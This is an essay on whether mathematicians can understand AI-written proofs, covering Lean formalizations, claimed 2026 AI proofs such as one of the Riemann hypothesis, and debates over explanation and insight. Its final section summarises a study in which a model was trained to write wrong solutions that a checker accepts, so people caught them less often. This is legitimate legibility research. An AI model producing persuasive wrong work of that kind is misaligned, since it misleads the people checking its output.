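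Kontorovich also presents one short proof at several levels of detail. The proof, from a well-known textbook by Walter Rudin, shows that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were m/n, with m and n not both even, then m² = 2n². So m² is even, m is even, and m² is divisible by 4. Then n² and n are even too, which is a contradiction. Claude broke this paragraph into eleven small lemmas, then turned them into a Lean outline with the proofs left blank. Filling in the proofs brought it to about 140 lines. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contains the theorem, so one line citing it is enough to prove it.

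Each version suits a different reader. Someone who wonders why m and n can't both be even will find the answer among the lemmas, and most people will never want the 140 lines. Students found that Leron's structured proofs jump around, in an order set by the author. A document that kept all the levels and let readers open any step would avoid this problem. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), Klowden and Tao expect that a call to a language model will replace "the proof is left to the reader" with a justification that people can read and a computer can check. Readers could then fill gaps easily, as long as they could tell which ones to ask about.

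The lowest level may be unreadable without doing harm. Kontorovich once needed to prove in Lean that the Riemann zeta function has absolute value at least 1 at every point near s = 1. This is obvious to a mathematician, because the function grows without limit there. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof proved it in a couple of dozen dense lines that even an expert could barely understand. Kontorovich didn't mind, since he already knew why it was true. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of famous conjectures for which nobody had a higher-level explanation.

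### September and October 2026

OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. There is little public evidence about what experts learned from reading the proof, because most of the argument was about credit. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been making progress on the problem before OpenAI started on it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that they announced a stronger solution on 20 November. Since they were already working on the problem, their solution is little evidence either way about whether OpenAI's text taught anyone anything.

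On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 more results. The one experts studied most closely is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 130 more. Under the Riemann hypothesis, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted (1,000 for a million). OpenAI's system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which replaces the square root, or power ½, with some fixed power less than 1. For primes up to a number with 100 digits, an error near the square root leaves almost half the digits of the prediction correct. With the power 0.9, only about the first seven digits would be reliable.

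Number theorists had unpacked this proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which contrasts it with other recent AI proofs. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It introduced no new concepts and used techniques that Dunn and another of its readers, Maksym Radziwiłł, had helped to develop. Like the topologists at Bowdoin to whom Thurston could explain part of his proof in two minutes, they already had the background. But they had only a text that no person had written, which counts against the idea that experts with the right background need to meet an author.

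Two of the October results come from theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is as hard as any problem in a huge class. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An expert could therefore identify what was new fairly soon, though being able to use it requires much more.

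The other is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles made of many conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It was that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every condition grows exponentially with the number of letters. OpenAI's system found a faster method. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than praising it, because it requires knowing which parts are unnecessary. But models can simplify proofs too, so whether the simpler proofs are evidence of human understanding depends on who did the simplifying.

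### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker took less than 28 minutes, whereas experts usually need months to check a proof of this importance.

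People still had to understand the statement. Kontorovich had described the danger a year earlier. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its library assigns one that is never supposed to matter. If that value had been 0, the usual wording of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false in Lean for that reason alone, and no checker would have flagged the problem. Kontorovich imagined an AI announcing a disproof in an enormous, incomprehensible file that rested only on this assigned value. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who had formalized the function, worked out that the value is not 0.

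Readers who wanted the argument had to extract it from the code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and the real figure was 60,000. Alpöge added that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

Bartosz Naskręcki built an online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the code. Its outline uses the zeros of the zeta function, the points where its value is 0. Apart from some harmless ones, each zero is a complex number whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that the real part is always ½. In simplified form, the proof runs as follows:

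1. For arbitrarily large Y, a certain combination of sums over primes stays below roughly √x for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for example from ten thousand to a million.
2. A zero with real part 0.6 would make that combination swing up and down by about x^0.6. Sooner or later an upward swing would break the limit in step 1, so no zero has real part greater than ½.
3. The zeros come in pairs with real parts that add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which step 2 rules out. So every real part is exactly ½.

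Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which combines several advanced parts of number theory. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, tried to get further by working with Claude, Codex and Gemini. With them he wrote a 164-page guide, which he posted the day after the release, and a 265-page version, which he posted a day later. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered statements in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, but it works through the simplest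 case in full. This is an attempt to do for a real proof what a list of sub-questions did for the sums of two squares. Lean has already confirmed the whole argument, but it is not yet clear whether mathematicians who work through the pieces will see why the inequality holds.

Others followed quickly, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists their work up to the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its previous length. Jimmie Adriazola had Claude draft a 73-page account that states which steps are accepted without proof. Axiom extended the method to families of related functions, assuming three published theorems. Such an extension would show real understanding if one person had made it alone, but a company that directs AI agents may be able to make it without anyone on its staff understanding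 the proof.

The same list includes a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. It was entirely human work, written in ordinary mathematical prose. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized it, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People could read Masullo's argument even though it proved nothing, whereas hardly anyone could read Alpöge's valid proof.

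Within days, experts had a convincing outline of Alpöge's proof, largely from having models read the code, but they had no explanation of step 1. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July that people understand a piece of mathematics when they can "make it fit in your brain", so that anyone who remembers the idea can work out the rest again. For example, he can reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. By that standard, the three steps fit in a brain, but nobody could regenerate the first. Four days after the release, Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

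On 1 December, when guides to the proof were already online, the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on it in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the theatre, so they evidently still thought an hour with an expert was worth attending. We don't know what they took from the lecture, and the example of Dr. A's students is a reason not to assume it was what Thorne meant to convey.

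### Who should do the digesting

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) calls the work that begins after a proof is correct "digestion". He describes a series of stages in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, write it up clearly, accept it and use it in their own work, and finally put it in textbooks, where a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so Tao expects "proof indigestion". Signs of this had already appeared in an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which held dozens of AI-written proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert had yet volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it.

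Mathematicians disagree about who should do the work of digesting AI-written proofs. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI reportedly offered to let Buckmaster write the article about its proof. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, objected that this either laundered the proof or put the whole burden of digestion on him. theHigherGeometer called turning more than a hundred pages of model output into a proper article "a monumental and thankless effort", and argued that OpenAI's own employees should do it or else admit that they publish mathematics they can't appreciate.

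A company can explain a proof that its own AI found. In August a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros of the zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from the 41.6 per cent that mathematicians had shown. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study the proof and write a concise note for experts. But the people best able to explain a proof are often outside the company that found it, as Dunn and Radziwiłł were. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation that Tao wrote in July of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

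Tao proposes a stricter rule, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's release would almost certainly have failed this test. But the release allowed Sernau, Rubinstein and the others to start, and keeping the code private until somebody at Anthropic could lecture on it might have delayed all of their work. Tao could reply that posting code is not the same as publishing a paper, and that journals should wait. That division seems sensible, though it leaves the unpaid work of explaining the theorem to whoever wants it explained.

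Jaffe and Quinn complained in 1993 that mathematicians get little credit for working out the details of somebody else's theorem. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett summarizes, think abundant proofs will change this. They imagine a city that uses gold as money, where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, people stop fighting over it. Similarly, once proofs are abundant, mathematicians may start to give credit for explaining theorems. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views are older than that. Hiring committees would first have to change how they judge candidates, and nobody has shown that they are doing so.

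Models can help with the writing, but Tao sees a risk even in good prose, because a model may remove the signs of difficulty and make the hard step read as smoothly as the routine ones. When people write up a proof, they tend to show where they had trouble, through an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao thinks readers learn from these signs where to slow down, and that the signs are one of the main ways a field's tacit knowledge spreads. As a young man, he learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through one of Bourgain's papers and covering it with frustrated notes.

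Harriss and Stange illustrate this with a story about printing. An early computer picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, contained small specks that seemed separate from the main shape. Benoit Mandelbrot had written about the specks, but the publisher took them for dirt and removed them. Mandelbrot had to draw them back by hand on the copies he gave away.

Tao's point is plausible, but he bases it on his own experience of reading Bourgain's difficult papers, which many other readers presumably gave up on. If the useful information is where the difficulty lies, an author or a model could also state it directly. Naskręcki's guide has a passage on this.

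### Whether a proof has to give insight

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, do not accept that Alpöge's code is a proof in the sense that matters to mathematicians. De Toffoli had earlier required that a proof be shareable, and they add that it must also be intelligible and give people insight. They point out that until recently anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. A proof also gave readers their own reasons to believe the theorem, so they could in principle check it without trusting anyone.

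The argument about trust is weaker than it looks, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on Alpöge's code, and dozens of people did. They have to trust the software, but they can compare several checkers written by different people. The classification of finite simple groups required more trust before it was formalized, since outsiders relied on the word of a few experts. If a proof must require no trust from any reader, much of twentieth-century mathematics also fails to meet that standard.

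The demand that a proof give insight is harder to answer, but it has an odd consequence. It implies that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved on 21 November, even though everybody who examined the evidence knew it was true, and that it may become proved next year without any change to the code. De Toffoli and Duede could say that the explanation, when it comes, will be the proof. It may be simpler to keep calling the code a proof and say that mathematicians want proofs both to establish truth and to give insight, and that this one only establishes truth.

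Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, takes roughly that view in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He values explaining why something is true above solving famous problems, but he thinks knowing that a statement is true also has value, "sometimes enormous", even if nobody finds the proof illuminating. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would want to know the answer, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood what made it true. The Riemann hypothesis supports both points. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof made all of them theorems at once, and nobody needed to understand step 1 for that.

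In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues against people who would keep AI away from certain problems so that humans can experience solving them. He thinks the aim of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery. He compares his opponents to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they learn so much from running the experiments.

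The comparison favours Juhász a little too much. A cure works on patients who know nothing about it, whereas much of a theorem's value to the public is the understanding that comes with it. Juhász partly allows for this by assuming a checkable, human-readable proof whose techniques others can study, but he wrote a month before 17 million lines of Lean appeared without a paper. His argument against banning AI still holds, since people can explain a proof only once it exists. But the benefit he describes now depends on somebody explaining the proof, and Idrissi insists that they will need time and recognition for that work.

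In his 1980s thesis on how programmers understand programs, Stan Letovsky described software that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each with a short name. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof is easier to understand the shorter it is, not counting anything already in a shared library of definitions and theorems. AI models may write incomprehensible proofs partly because they don't introduce definitions that would save repetition.

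The proof about sums of two squares is one sentence for a reader who knows about Gaussian integers. Thurston's shared background is a library of this kind, though it differs from person to person. The right concepts can make a proof much shorter, which may be why Alpöge thinks the next task is to find better ones. He has said that any real difficulty means mathematicians' current setup is "just dumb at the moment".

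Length can't be the only criterion, however. A proof assistant verifies the identity behind the sums of two squares with a single command, which is shorter than either proof and explains nothing. AlphaProof's couple of dozen lines about the zeta function were also short. Letovsky, who admits he is not a mathematician, expects that there are other criteria. Sernau's shortened proof will be a fair test of Letovsky's idea, because people can compare what they learn from 300,000 lines with what they learned from 17 million.

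### Can people follow what models write?

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model to get the right answers to word problems and gave people little time to judge whether each of its worked solutions was correct. Training for correct answers alone made the solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from a model with less of this training.

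The researchers then rewarded the model for correct solutions that a much smaller checker model also accepted. As this training went on, people became better at judging the solutions, although the researchers had not trained the model on human opinions. The model lost some accuracy as a result. The researchers also trained a model to write wrong solutions that the checker would accept, and people became worse at catching those. The models are now obsolete and the problems were easy, but the experiment showed that correctness and legibility can diverge under training, and that developers can train for legibility separately. It tested only whether people could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, not whether they understood them.

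The second round of First Proof, a newer study, used much harder problems. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never posted online. Tao reports that experts refereed the solutions from four AI systems for both correctness and quality of writing. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. So by mid-2026 models could sometimes write proofs that specialists found acceptable to read, though the referees were experts in the relevant field and the contributors already knew an answer.

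Mathematicians complain about the same fault outside such tests. Tao finds that models dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting part, or even obscure it. Idrissi writes that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point "in a turn of phrase". Both use models regularly and say the models help them, which makes their complaint more credible.

Neither Kirchner's experiment nor First Proof measured what readers could do afterwards. A researcher could measure this using the guides to the Riemann proof, which differ in length and include at least two whose text was mostly written by a model. The researcher could give the guides to number theorists and ask questions like those that Mejía-Ramos and colleagues designed for students. One question might be why the proof never has to deal directly with zeros whose real part is less than ½, which a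 reader who has understood the pairing in step 3 can answer in a sentence. Another might be which part of step 1 would fail for a function that resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the line, though at the end of November it was not clear that anyone could answer that.
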